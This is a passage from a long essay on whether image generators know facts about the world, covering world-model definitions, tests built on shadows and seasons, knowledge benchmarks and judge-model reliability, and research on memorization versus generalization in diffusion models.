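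In the bathtub scene, moving the window should move the shadow, but changing the colour of the tiles should not. Image generators start from random noise, so even two pictures made from the same prompt will differ in many ways. The comparison should therefore use many pictures and record only which side the shadow falls on.

Harding and Sharadin admit that no behavioural test can distinguish two processes that agree on every input, and suggest looking inside the model in such cases. They also concede that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a generator with a stored answer for every scene anyone will ever request would be as good as one with a rule, at least for its users. In practice, people keep requesting new scenes, so the difference between stored answers and a rule eventually shows.

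*The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. The badge results don't fit neatly into either category, because SenseNova-U1 needed further training before it could name most of the shapes, but that training didn't contain the answers.

### Surface statistics and world models

Some critics accept that these systems perform well but say that they have learned only "surface statistics", meaning correlations in the data, and no model of what produced it. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether the image generator Stable Diffusion just associates words with pixel values or has something like a model of cars, roads and where cars usually stand. They found that it used an internal representation of depth to make its pictures.

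A diffusion model is trained to predict noise, but it could learn to track the direction of the light if that helps it do so. Sceptics often argue that such a model only predicts noise, because that is what it was trained to do. Millière and Buckner call the equivalent argument about language models the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of how the system works. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare training with evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced people who track the truth about some things, because doing so helped them reproduce. This answers the sceptics' argument but doesn't show that any particular network tracks the light.

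A more careful sceptic says that models succeed on scenes similar to their training examples and fail on less similar ones. This disagreement is about regularities in how models behave, and experiments with unfamiliar scenes can settle it case by case.

The distinction between statistics and a model of the world is also somewhat blurry. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of some geography, so a map found inside a language model may have been in the data from the start. They set out conditions to exclude such cases.

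Let $w$ be the state of the world, $z$ the activations that the network computes when it receives data about that state, and $\varphi(w)$ the property of interest, such as the direction of the light. The network contains a world model of this property if some simple function $g$, such as a weighted sum, reads it from the activations:

$$g(z) = \varphi(w)$$

The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the property from the network's input. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read the property from the output, which means the task didn't force the network to represent it. It is *causal* if it affects the output in a predictable way. For example, in a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, one artificial neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at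 zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

These conditions rule out some tempting findings about image generators. Suppose a probe detects which half of a picture is brighter. Subtracting one half's total brightness from the other's gives the same answer, even on the noisy input, because noise largely cancels out over many pixels. So this variable is neither learned nor emergent. Distance from the camera is a better candidate, because a weighted sum of pixels estimates it poorly at best.

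Much of the remaining disagreement is about the term "world model". *OpenWorldLib* (2026) doesn't count text-to-video generators as world models, because they don't perceive and interact with an environment, though it grants that they show some understanding of physics. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a video generator as a world model combined with a renderer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only a representation of the current state, not an ability to predict what actions would do. People could therefore agree on the results of every experiment with a video generator and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

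Saying that an image generator knows a property raises the factual question of whether the network has a variable for that property and uses it. The answer may be mixed. For example, a network trained on the board game Othello had an internal model of the board, but later studies found that it also relied on various fragile shortcuts.

Even a world model may not amount to understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) draws on Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of falling dominoes. Suppose the computer tests whether 641 is prime, and a certain domino stays standing. One can explain this by tracing which dominoes hit which. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but a perfect simulation of the dominoes need not include that fact.

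### Hard cases

An association between two features in a machine's pictures counts as knowledge only if the machine supplies one feature when given the other. A photocopier produces correct shadows whenever the originals have them, so a tally of its output would show a strong association between windows and shadows. But if someone covers the shadow on an original, the copier leaves a blank, and if someone moves the shadow to the wrong side, the copier reproduces the mistake.

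The copier is a harder case for claims about internal variables. A pattern of electric charge on its drum carries information about the shadow, and altering the pattern would alter the copy. But carrying information is very common. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature. The copier doesn't qualify because the shadow was just as easy to read from the original, so the drum's pattern isn't learned.

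A generator that has memorised a film poster supplies details that the prompt leaves out. Given only the title of the second Harry Potter film, ChatGPT drew Harry with a sword. It makes little sense to ask whether this is a regularity, because there is only one such poster. Relying on memory doesn't disqualify the generator from knowing this kind of fact, since people also have to memorise what is on a poster. A fairer test changes the setting. If the generator can draw the poster torn in half on a bus shelter, or draw the sword by itself when asked for the object in Harry's hand, it can use the fact apart from the stored picture. If it can only reproduce the whole poster, the evidence shows only that it associates the title with that picture.

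A painter who has never studied optics may still paint convincing reflections in lakes, perhaps by turning the scene upside down below the waterline. That works well for a tree at the water's edge but fails for a hill set back from the shore, because a reflection shows the scene as if from a point below the surface, where the bank hides more of the hill. A painter who also gets the hill right has learned a regularity that holds in new cases, and could probably spot a bad reflection in someone else's picture, a form of transfer that needs no words. It would be odd to deny that this painter knows how reflections look, so knowledge can't generally require the ability to state a law.

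When a model draws depth well but can't report it, the significance of that failure depends on the model's design. A plain diffusion generator produces no text, so its failure to describe depth is as uninformative as an infant's failure to describe gravity. If a unified model, which can answer written questions, does well on other questions of the same kind but fails on depth, that is evidence against transfer from drawing to language. It isn't evidence against a regularity in the model's drawings or a variable that guides them.

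### Whether to use the word "knows"

The painter has what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowing how, as opposed to knowing that something is the case. Ryle held that knowing how comes first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains. He argued that considering a truth is itself something one can do intelligently or stupidly. If acting intelligently always required considering some truth first, then considering that truth intelligently would require considering another one first, and so on without end.

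An image generator can know that something is true as well as know how to draw things. Knowing how to draw accounts fairly well for shadows, but putting a 10 on Arvenbrock's jersey takes more than skill at drawing numerals. The model must have picked up a particular fact that fits in a short sentence, even if it can't produce the sentence.

The case for using "knows" is mainly practical. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a language model if this helps explain its success and predict its behaviour. They give four standards for an internal representation of truth, which a model can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. For light in an image generator, accuracy would mean that an internal variable matches the real direction of the light, and coherence that shadows and highlights in one picture agree. Uniformity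 would mean that the same variable works in pictures of bathrooms and beaches, and use that changing it changes the shadows. If a generator met all four standards, it would behave so much like something that knows where the light is that it would be awkward to avoid the word.

Accuracy alone would not justify saying that an image generator knows something. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not".

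One argument against the word "knows" is that it leads people to expect all the abilities that usually come with human knowledge. A person who knows a jersey number can say it, write it down and notice a misprint, but generators often have one of these abilities without the others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object similarly to "understands" and would rather ask whether a network has a world model in their sense.

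A deeper objection is that pictures don't assert anything. A generator will draw a unicorn as readily as a horse, without claiming that either exists. Asking for a realistic photograph helps, because a wrong shadow is then a mistake. But this tests whether the picture looks like a photograph, and photographs can differ from the world. People smile more in photographs than at other times, so a generator that makes nearly everyone smile has learned correctly what photographs look like but would be a poor guide to how often people smile.

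These objections are good reasons to say which claim "knows" stands for, but not to stop using the word. SenseNova-U1 had at least learned to associate long training captions with jersey numbers. After further training, it could sometimes answer a short question with the right number by drawing the jersey first, but not by using words alone.

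## From a correct detail in a picture to a claim about knowledge

Anyone who claims that an image generator has learned how shadows fall, or when winter comes, usually starts from a picture in which it got such a thing right. Getting from the picture to the claim takes five premises:

1. The prompt neither named nor described the detail.
2. The generator would be unlikely to draw the detail by chance or by default.
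3. The generator did not copy the detail from a training picture.
4. The detail came from the generator's own weights, not from a prompt rewriter or a web search.
5. The detail changes correctly when the circumstances change.

Each premise excludes a rival explanation. If the prompt asked for the shadow, for example, the picture shows only that the generator followed instructions. If all five premises hold, the best remaining explanation is that the generator has learned some link between the circumstances and the detail. Ruling out copying and outside help requires evidence about the training set and the rest of the system. Anyone with access to a generator can test the other premises by choosing prompts carefully and looking at the pictures.

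Whether a prompt states a detail is partly a matter of degree. "A snowy street in Toronto" doesn't mention coats, but so many pictures of snowy streets contain them that a generator needs to have learned little more than the word "snowy" to draw one. For "a street in Toronto in January", the generator has to infer the season from the city and the month, and then the clothes from the season. The more inferences a correct detail requires, the more we can conclude from it about what the generator has learned.

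A default is what a generator draws when the prompt leaves out the relevant circumstance. One can measure it by deleting the words that state that circumstance. If "a street in Toronto" already produces snow in most pictures, snow in the pictures made after adding "in January" to the prompt is no evidence that the month made a difference.

### What a picture has to settle

A picture has to include details that a sentence can leave out. Someone who writes "a man waited for a bus in Sydney in January" need not decide what he was wearing. A picture of the scene has to show him in short sleeves, a coat or something else, show the trees with or without leaves, and have light coming from some direction. One prompt therefore produces dozens of details that nobody asked for. By contrast, asking a model "What season is it in Sydney in January?" already reveals that the season matters.

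An image generator usually has to draw something even where it has learned nothing useful, although a close-up, fog or darkness can sometimes hide the detail. A Sydney bus needs a route number, and the generator will paint one whether or not it has any information about Sydney's buses. Some correct details will therefore be guesses, like some of the right answers in an exam where nobody may leave a blank.

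A single picture looks equally definite whether it rests on knowledge or on a guess, but we can distinguish the two by comparing pictures made from different starting noise. If the man wears short sleeves in 10 of 20 pictures and a coat in the other 10, the generator probably hasn't connected the city and month with clothing. If he wears short sleeves in 19, something has made short sleeves more likely than a coat.

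A picture contains so many details that some are bound to be right, so a viewer who picks out the correct ones afterwards can make any generator look knowledgeable. Viewers can avoid this by writing down what would count as correct before they see the pictures.

### Two streets in January

Suppose a generator makes 20 pictures from the prompt "a street in Sydney in January" and 20 from "a street in Toronto in January", and there is snow on the ground in 1 of the Sydney pictures and 15 of the Toronto pictures.

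One explanation is that the generator knows what season it is in each city. Suppose this predicts snow in 5% of Sydney pictures and 80% of Toronto pictures. Another is that it draws snow by default whenever a prompt mentions January, which predicts 80% in both cities. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable the actual pictures are under one explanation than under the other. The two explanations agree about Toronto, so the Toronto pictures cancel out and only Sydney counts:

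$$\frac{P(\text{pictures}\mid\text{knows the season})}{P(\text{pictures}\mid\text{snow by default})}=\frac{0.05\times 0.95^{19}}{0.80\times 0.20^{19}}\approx 4.5\times 10^{11}$$

The pictures are about 450 billion times more probable if the generator knows the season.

That default was easy to beat, because it predicted far too much snow in Sydney. A fairer rival draws snow equally often in every city, at whatever rate fits the results best. Snow appears in 16 of the 40 pictures, so this rate is 40%. Now the Toronto pictures matter too:

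$$\frac{(0.05\times 0.95^{19})\,(0.80^{15}\times 0.20^{5})}{0.40^{16}\times 0.60^{24}}\approx 10^{5}$$

The ratio is about 100,000 to one even against a rival hypothesis adjusted after the fact, so forty pictures are more than enough to reject the idea that the generator ignores the city.

These pictures can't show that the generator knows about hemispheres. It may only associate Sydney with sunshine, because its training data included thousands of pictures of beaches and the Opera House under a blue sky, and it would then draw the same street in any month. Both explanations predict snow in 5% of the Sydney pictures and 80% of the Toronto ones, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more pictures from the same two prompts wouldn't change it. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so someone who initially thought the sunshine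 explanation three times as likely should still think so.

To separate the two explanations, one has to change the month. Coats are a better test than snow, because people in Sydney wear coats in July, but it almost never snows there, even in winter. The table shows each explanation's prediction for how many people wear coats.

| Prompt | Knows both hemispheres | January is winter everywhere | Sydney is always warm |
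|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney in January | few | most | few |
| Toronto in January | most | most | most |
| Sydney in July | most | few | few |
| Toronto in July | few | few | few |

Only the prompt about Sydney in July can distinguish a generator that knows the seasons in both hemispheres from one that just associates Sydney with sunshine. Suppose knowledge predicts coats in 70% of those pictures and the association predicts them in 10%. The likelihood ratio is then $7^{13}/3^{7}$, or about 44 million to one, in favour of knowledge if 13 of 20 pictures show coats, and about 8 million to one in favour of the association if only 2 do.

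Even if thirteen pictures showed coats, there would be another possible explanation. The generator might have learned what Sydney, Melbourne and other southern cities look like in July separately, without learning anything that connects them. Testing this requires places with few photographs in the training set. Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, has snow in July and little in January, but it is fairly famous, so a set of small towns in Patagonia and New Zealand would be better. The more obscure the towns a generator gets right, the less plausible it is that it memorized each one separately.

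So 20 pictures from each of 20 towns are much more informative than 400 from one town. The huge ratios above describe how one generator responds to two prompts and aren't evidence about Melbourne.

### Benchmarks of world knowledge

Several research groups have turned this kind of inference into benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a fixed method of grading. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, wrote 1,000 prompts that mostly describe a thing without naming it, such as "the plant often gifted on Mother's Day" for a carnation. GPT-4o graded each picture from 0 to 2 on consistency with the prompt ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$). The overall score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

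$$\frac{0.7\,C+0.2\,R+0.1\,A}{2}$$

A flawless photograph of the wrong flower scores 0.30, because it gets 0 for consistency but full marks for everything else. The best of the 20 models, FLUX.1-dev, scored 0.50, only 0.20 more.

Niu and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace each description with the answer, so that the prompt was just "Carnation". FLUX.1-dev's score rose to 0.73, and the unified model Janus-Pro-7B's rose from 0.35 to 0.71. Because the two models scored almost equally with the answer in the prompt, most of the gap between them on the original prompts must have come from working out what to draw rather than drawing it.

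One of the prompts is "The Statue of Liberty at 10 PM Dubai time". At that hour it is early afternoon in New York, so a daylight picture is correct. But photographs usually show the statue by day, so a generator that ignored the time would also pass. Adding the same prompt with 10 AM, when it is the middle of the night in New York, would fix this. A generator that adjusts for the time difference would get both prompts right, one that ignores the time would get only the first, and one that takes the hour literally would get neither.

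Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Align Beyond Prompts*, took particular care to keep the answer out of the prompt. Six people collected about 4,000 facts that a picture could show. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write scenes that depended on these facts without stating them, but it repeatedly included the facts in the text. Asked to imply that chameleons change colour, it wrote about a chameleon whose skin was "changing color to blend with the leaves". People filtered and revised the results, which left 2,060 prompts. One was "a chameleon camouflaged on a red leaf", for which the picture should show a red chameleon.

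The chameleon also shows that a picture can score well on a benchmark by matching a popular belief. Real chameleons change colour mainly to signal to one another and control their temperature, and most would not turn red on a red leaf. A generator that learned this from wildlife photographs would score worse on the item than one that learned from cartoons.

GPT-4o also graded these pictures, against an average of about nine points per prompt. A picture's score is the share of points it satisfies, and some points only require what the prompt mentions, such as a chameleon and a red leaf. A picture can therefore score well while missing the one fact the prompt was meant to test. Across the benchmark, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, which is modest but higher than the 0.19 for the best of the older automatic measures.

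*WorldGenBench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses much more demanding checklists. One prompt describes a farmer in Afghanistan's Bamiyan Valley in late autumn 2001, looking at the remains of the Great Buddha. The checklist requires signs of blasting in the niche where the statue stood (the Taliban had blown it up that year), stone banks along the terraces, local Hazara dress and stubble in the fields. The benchmark has 732 prompts on history and culture (three for each of 244 countries and regions) and 340 on science.

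OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator came first in both of these benchmarks. It satisfied 82% of the points in *Align Beyond Prompts* but only 24% of the cultural points and 20% of the scientific ones in *WorldGenBench*. None of these percentages measures the generator's share of world knowledge. The checklist for the farmer has no easy points for including a farmer, and the judge was instructed to accept an item only if the picture showed it fully and unambiguously. Scores like these can rank generators tested on the same benchmark, but the percentages mean little by themselves.

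### How KnowVis grades a picture

The most detailed of these benchmarks is *KnowVis*, from KlingAI, a maker of image and video generators. Its main part divides knowledge into 240 small "atomic" points, such as buoyancy, local time in different time zones, and the key components of Japanese architecture. It has 1,622 prompts, about seven for each point.

A language model wrote candidate prompts, a second model filtered them, and people screened the rest. Several of the rejected prompts had flaws that would make it hard to infer knowledge from the pictures. One asked for a falling ball with the formula for acceleration written beside it, which gave the answer away. Another asked for the "most reasonable posture" of a person moving freely in the Dead Sea. The intended answer was floating, but people also stand, swim and sit there, so no picture could clearly be wrong. A third asked for clocks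 in Tokyo and Los Angeles "in the morning" without specifying which city.

Each prompt that passed comes with a checklist. For "Draw a torii gate at the entrance of a traditional Japanese shrine", a picture must satisfy three required items:

- It contains a gate with two upright pillars and a bar across the top.
- The gate has the features of a Japanese torii, and is not, for example, a Chinese archway with elaborate eaves.
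- The surroundings suggest the approach to a shrine, with a path and either a natural forest or traditional wooden buildings.

Optional items cover things the generator might add, such as a written label, but they don't affect the score in this part of the benchmark. If $r_i$ is 1 when a picture satisfies required item $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score for a picture with $N$ required items is

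$$S=\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Because the item scores are multiplied, one failed item makes a prompt's score zero. In a sample of 50 prompts, each had nearly six required items on average. A generator that satisfied each of six items 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 53% of prompts. The rule makes lucky passes rarer, but a generator that knows much of what a prompt requires can still fail because it drew one detail badly, such as a pillar.

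The torii prompt doesn't mention pillars or a forest, but it does name the gate, so a generator could draw one correctly just by having learned what pictures captioned "torii" look like. The KlingAI team calls this explicit recall, and 81.5% of the prompts are of this type. Another 16.5% require some reasoning or calculation. Only 2%, or 33 prompts, describe a situation and leave the generator to supply a fact that the prompt doesn't name. Most of the benchmark therefore tests associations between names and appearances, across a wide range of subjects.

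The team tested ten generators on 240 prompts that it had not used while developing the grading. Google's Nano Banana 2 came first, followed by ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite and Recraft V4. KlingAI's own Kling Image 3.0 Omni came ninth and Midjourney V7 last, even though Midjourney's pictures were among the more attractive. Nano Banana 2 had web and image search switched on, so its lead may come partly from pages it looked up.

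Generators were better at including the right objects than at getting relations and labels right. Much of the interesting knowledge is about relations. For example, a generator can draw a convincing shadow but put it on the wrong side of a bathtub, given where the window is.

When the team rewrote the 240 prompts to spell out the relevant facts, the pass rate rose from 27% to 41%. For prompts that had left a fact implicit, it rose from 33% to 67%, but those rates would fit a group of only three prompts, in which case the increase is one extra passing picture. The overall gain is more reliable, and it means the generators could draw some things they left out when the prompt didn't mention them. Even with the facts spelled out, most pictures still failed.

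*KnowVis* does not test whether details change correctly with circumstances. It uses about seven prompts per point to vary the scene, but it grades each checklist separately and has no matched pairs of prompts in which one change should reverse the answer. A generator that always drew torii gates in front of a forest would pass the torii prompt, even if it drew every other kind of gate that way too.

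### The judge's mistakes

A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded each picture against the checklist, using the prompt, notes on what to accept and sometimes a reference photograph. To check the judge, people graded 480 pictures from six generators. The judge agreed with them on 94.5% of checklist items and 88.1% of final verdicts. Agreement on verdicts is lower because a mistake on any one item can change the verdict.

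The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass easily. In a subset that five people graded, the majority passed 78% of the items, so a judge that passed every item without looking at the pictures would have agreed with the majority 78% of the time.

The published error rates imply that people failed 297 of the 480 pictures. The judge passed 44 of those and failed 13 that people had passed. It therefore passed 214 pictures (45%), while people passed 183 (38%). About one in five of the judge's passes (44 of 214) were wrong, and this is the error rate that matters for inferring knowledge from a correct picture.

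These figures may be favourable because the team had used half of the 480 pictures to refine the judge's instructions. When the team ran the same judge again with the same settings, agreement fell to 91.7% on items and 83.5% on verdicts. Two other judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, did about as well as the first judge did in its second run.

The ranking of generators was more robust than the individual verdicts. Every judge put the same two generators on top, and none moved a generator by more than two places. GPT-5.5 was one of these judges, so it is unlikely that Nano Banana 2 won because a Google model was grading it. A lenient judge can raise every generator's score without changing the ranking, but its leniency can still lead to a false claim that a particular generator knows a particular fact.

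The judge was also less reliable on some kinds of items than others. It agreed with people on only 89% of items about relations between objects. It confused directions, in one case accepting that a bride had her back to a group of women when she was facing them and had her back to the viewer. It also tended to pass an item if one object satisfied it, even when another object of the same kind was wrong. A test of shadows would be prone to both errors, because it depends on directions and a picture may contain nine correct shadows and one wrong one.

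Human graders also disagree with each other. Five annotators were unanimous on 83% of the items they all graded, so perfect agreement with a human grader is not a sensible target.

Judges do worse on specialised material. In *Knowledge Visualization*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from high-school textbook illustrations, and their judge, Qwen2.5-VL, agreed with experts 80% of the time. Each concept has a prompt in English and one in Chinese, and scores could differ sharply between the two even though both require the same knowledge. With the short prompts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 63% on geography in Chinese and 14% in English. Either the generator could use much more of what it had learned when the prompt was in Chinese, or the grading treated the two languages differently, for instance in how it assessed labels. In both cases, a score from one language is a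 poor measure of what the generator knows about geography.

### Defaults and the photographs behind them

Suppose a generator gets details right that the prompt didn't reveal, and careful graders confirm this. A critic can still object that the generator has learned what photographs look like, which isn't the same as learning what the world is like.

There is good evidence for part of this objection. *DIMCIM* (2025) introduces two measurements: how varied a generator's pictures are when the prompt names an object but none of its properties, and whether the generator can produce a property when the prompt specifies it. For a generator with known training data, the first measurement correlated strongly with the properties in the training images. In some cases, though, a property was better represented in training but the generated pictures were no more varied.

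A generator's defaults can be accurate because its training pictures were representative in that respect. If most photographed refrigerators are white, white refrigerators in the output may reflect only that fact. Where photographs are unrepresentative, the same process produces misleading defaults, such as faces that smile more often than people usually do.

Defaults can also be narrower than the training pictures. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, generated 100,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object with each of thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained image classifiers only on the generated pictures and tested them on real photographs. Newer generators follow prompts better and make more realistic pictures, yet classifiers trained on their output did worse when the prompts gave only the name of the object. Adamkiewicz and colleagues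 conclude that newer models have collapsed towards a narrow range of attractive images. Tuning generators to make pictures people like is a plausible cause, but the experiments compare finished models, so they don't isolate it.

This matters for the example of the two streets. If 60% of the training photographs of Sydney in January were sunny, a generator that reproduced the training data would draw sun in about 12 of 20 pictures. One tuned for attractive pictures might draw it in all 20. The extra eight would only reflect that people like sunshine, so they wouldn't be further evidence of knowledge. For the same reason, a lack of variety doesn't mean a lack of knowledge. *DIMCIM* reports that the diffusion model LDM2.1 drew refrigerators with little variety in colour when the prompt didn't mention colour, but could draw them in many colours on request.

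The argument from unstated details can rest on how a detail changes when something else in the prompt changes. It doesn't have to rest on defaults, which reflect what is common in the training pictures. For example, *WISE* includes a prompt for a close-up of a maple leaf in summer. People often photograph maples in autumn, when the leaves are red, so a generator that follows the overall frequencies may well draw a red leaf. A generator that draws green leaves for summer and red ones for autumn has learned how their colour depends on the season.

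A critic can point out that this dependence is also in the photographs, since pictures captioned "summer" show green leaves. But they show green leaves because maples are green in summer, so the pattern in the photographs reflects a fact about the trees. Most people in Toronto who know that Sydney is hot in January learned it from pictures and other people's reports, and we don't conclude that they know only about pictures and reports.

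The rest of the objection applies to details that photographers choose. They choose sunny days, tidy kitchens and smiling people, so how often a generator shows these things is a poor guide to how common they are. Photographers have much less control over other details. They can wait for the sun to come out, but shadows will fall away from it whether or not that suits the composition. Coats in July and bare trees in winter are intermediate cases, since a photographer might avoid them but usually has no reason to. Shadows, reflections and the effects of gravity are therefore better subjects than weather or facial expressions, provided that the test really changes the circumstances and doesn't just count how often the usual picture is right.

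## Copied images and general knowledge

A generator can get a shadow right by copying a training photograph, such as one of a tub beside a window, because the camera recorded the shadow correctly. The third premise of the argument from pictures to knowledge is that the generator didn't copy. This premise usually holds for whole pictures but is harder to establish for parts of them. A generator can also make a new picture without relying on any knowledge of the scene.

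### Whole copies, copied parts and new mixtures

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, define a copy by its distance from a training image. If $a$ and $b$ are two images, each made up of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, the distance is

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

They count a picture as a copy if this distance is at most 0.15, which is a strict test. The image generator Stable Diffusion can draw an easily recognisable Barack Obama, but the picture they examined was more than 0.3 away from every training image, so it did not count as a copy.

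A generator can also copy only part of an image. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) say that a picture contains copied content if an object in it appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as flipping or cropping. A new picture of a living room with a copied sofa would count. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites research showing that partial copying is harder to detect than whole-image copying.

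Recombination uses material from many images, such as a piano from one and a greenhouse from another. It differs from partial copying mainly in the size of the pieces, since at the smallest scale every picture consists of colours that also occur in the training set. In the bathtub example, if the window and the shadow came from the same piece, the generator copied the relation between them. If they came from different photographs, something in the generator had to match the shadow to the window.

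### How often generators copy

The first measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Nasr and colleagues prompted it with the captions of the 350,000 most-repeated images in its training set. They recovered 94 images that met their numerical definition of a copy, or 109 when they also judged by eye. The higher count is about one in 3,200, even though they had chosen images especially likely to be copied. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

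Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most repeated images in its training set. This doesn't show that Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion, which was tested on its 350,000 most repeated images, because the top 1,000 are easier targets. A test on images chosen for being unusual gives better evidence, since Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 and Stable Diffusion none of 10,000.

Somepalli and colleagues instead generated 9,000 pictures from randomly chosen captions. About 170 (1.88%) scored above 0.5 on a measure of similarity to some training image, and many of the 170 contained copied material. The figure includes some pictures that weren't copies, but it also leaves out copies of images outside the 12 million the team could search, which made up less than 0.6% of the training data. None of the pictures matched the image its caption came from.

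Copying falls sharply as the training set grows. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models on different numbers of tiny photographs and generated 500 pictures from each model. With 100 training photographs, 483 of the 500 pictures were copies. The number of copies fell to about 400 with 200 photographs, 103 with 500, between two and six with 1,000, and zero with 2,000 or more.

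These numbers don't carry over directly to large generators, whose networks can store far more. Repetition also makes a large training set behave partly like a small one, because the network trains on the same images many times. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies are much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. It distinguishes these from template copies, which keep the layout of a training image but change some parts.

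Copying rates for today's leading generators are harder to obtain. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that produce memorised images, so researchers couldn't run comparable studies on other models. The evidence so far suggests that generators will rarely reproduce a whole training photograph when given an ordinary prompt for a bathroom, but may well copy a famous painting or film poster when asked for one.

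### Why diffusion models make new pictures at all

Minimising the pixel error completely would lead to copying because the best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images. If these are $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \ldots$ and the network receives a noisy image $x_t$, the average is, ignoring captions,

$$m(x_t)=\sum_i w_i\,x^{(i)},\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

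The weight $w_i$ is large when the noisy image is close to training image $i$. Each denoising step moves the picture towards the average, which brings it closer to the images that already have the most weight and increases their weight further. Before long, one training image has nearly all the weight, and the picture turns into that image.

Real networks make new pictures because they fall short of this ideal. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) describes two ways they do so. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot store it, however long training lasts. A network can store a smaller set, but it starts copying only late in training, as Urfin and colleagues also found, and training can stop before then. Majhi and Bagchi's results fit this account, since the number of copies rose to 24 when they trained a model on 1,000 photographs for three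 times as long.

The best evidence that networks learn something general comes from Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then had both generate pictures from the same starting noise. With up to 100 photographs in each set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble photographs in either set.

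Neither network could have copied such a face, since the other produced it from different photographs. The face must come from what the two sets have in common and from the design of the networks. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that their test measures how much a network's output depends on its particular training images, and two networks can agree and both be wrong.

### New pictures without a model of the scene

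In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain how a convolutional network can make new pictures by combining patches of its training images. The network changes each pixel based on a small neighbourhood around it, so it can't compare the whole noisy image with whole training images. The best it can do is compare each neighbourhood with patches of the same size from anywhere in the training images, and move the central pixel towards the central pixels of the best matches. Different parts of the picture therefore come to match patches from different training images.

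Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. A network that sees only three-by-three squares can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the same colour as most of the square around it, such as a broad black stripe on white. There are a vast number of these patterns, and all except the two training images contain an edge between black and white. The pictures with edges are new, but they don't depend on knowledge of anything.

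The theory also predicts individual pictures. Given the same starting noise as a trained network, it accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output on four standard sets of small images. That figure is for the median picture and the best-predicted type of network. The theory reproduced the network's mistakes too, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

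Patchwork can produce some details that the prompt doesn't state, such as a convincing gleam on a tap, because they fit inside a small patch. A shadow that falls away from a distant window doesn't fit in a small patch, but the patches are larger at the start of denoising, when the layout takes shape, and one of them could cover both window and shadow. However, the larger the patch, the closer the process comes to copying a photograph. Relations between distant parts of a picture are therefore better evidence of knowledge than local realism, as long as the scene is new.

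Patchwork could also account for some of the agreement between the two face networks, because 100,000 faces in one set contain much the same small patches as 100,000 in another. It explains modern generators less completely. These use attention, a mechanism that passes information between distant parts of the image. For a network with attention, the patchwork theory explained about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a theory in which the network copies whole images. Kamb and Ganguli observed that this network often seemed to form a coherent object from the patches, but they don't have a theory of how it does so.

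Later researchers disagree about what causes the patchwork. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) draws on a 2025 study by Lukoianov and colleagues, who attribute it mainly to the data, because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and a network relies on them. If they are right, a network could also learn to rely on distant pixels where those are informative, for example by using a window to predict a shadow. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) finds that neither explanation is enough. With the same training data, seemingly minor changes to a network's design, such as how it treats the border of an image, changed the pictures considerably.

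Restricting a network to small patches of an image can also help it generalise. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), researchers trained networks on images that each contained one object, with the object's location as an input. When they later specified several locations, the restricted network drew up to five objects, while a standard network still drew one. The standard network had apparently learned that every picture contains a single object.

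### Searching the training set

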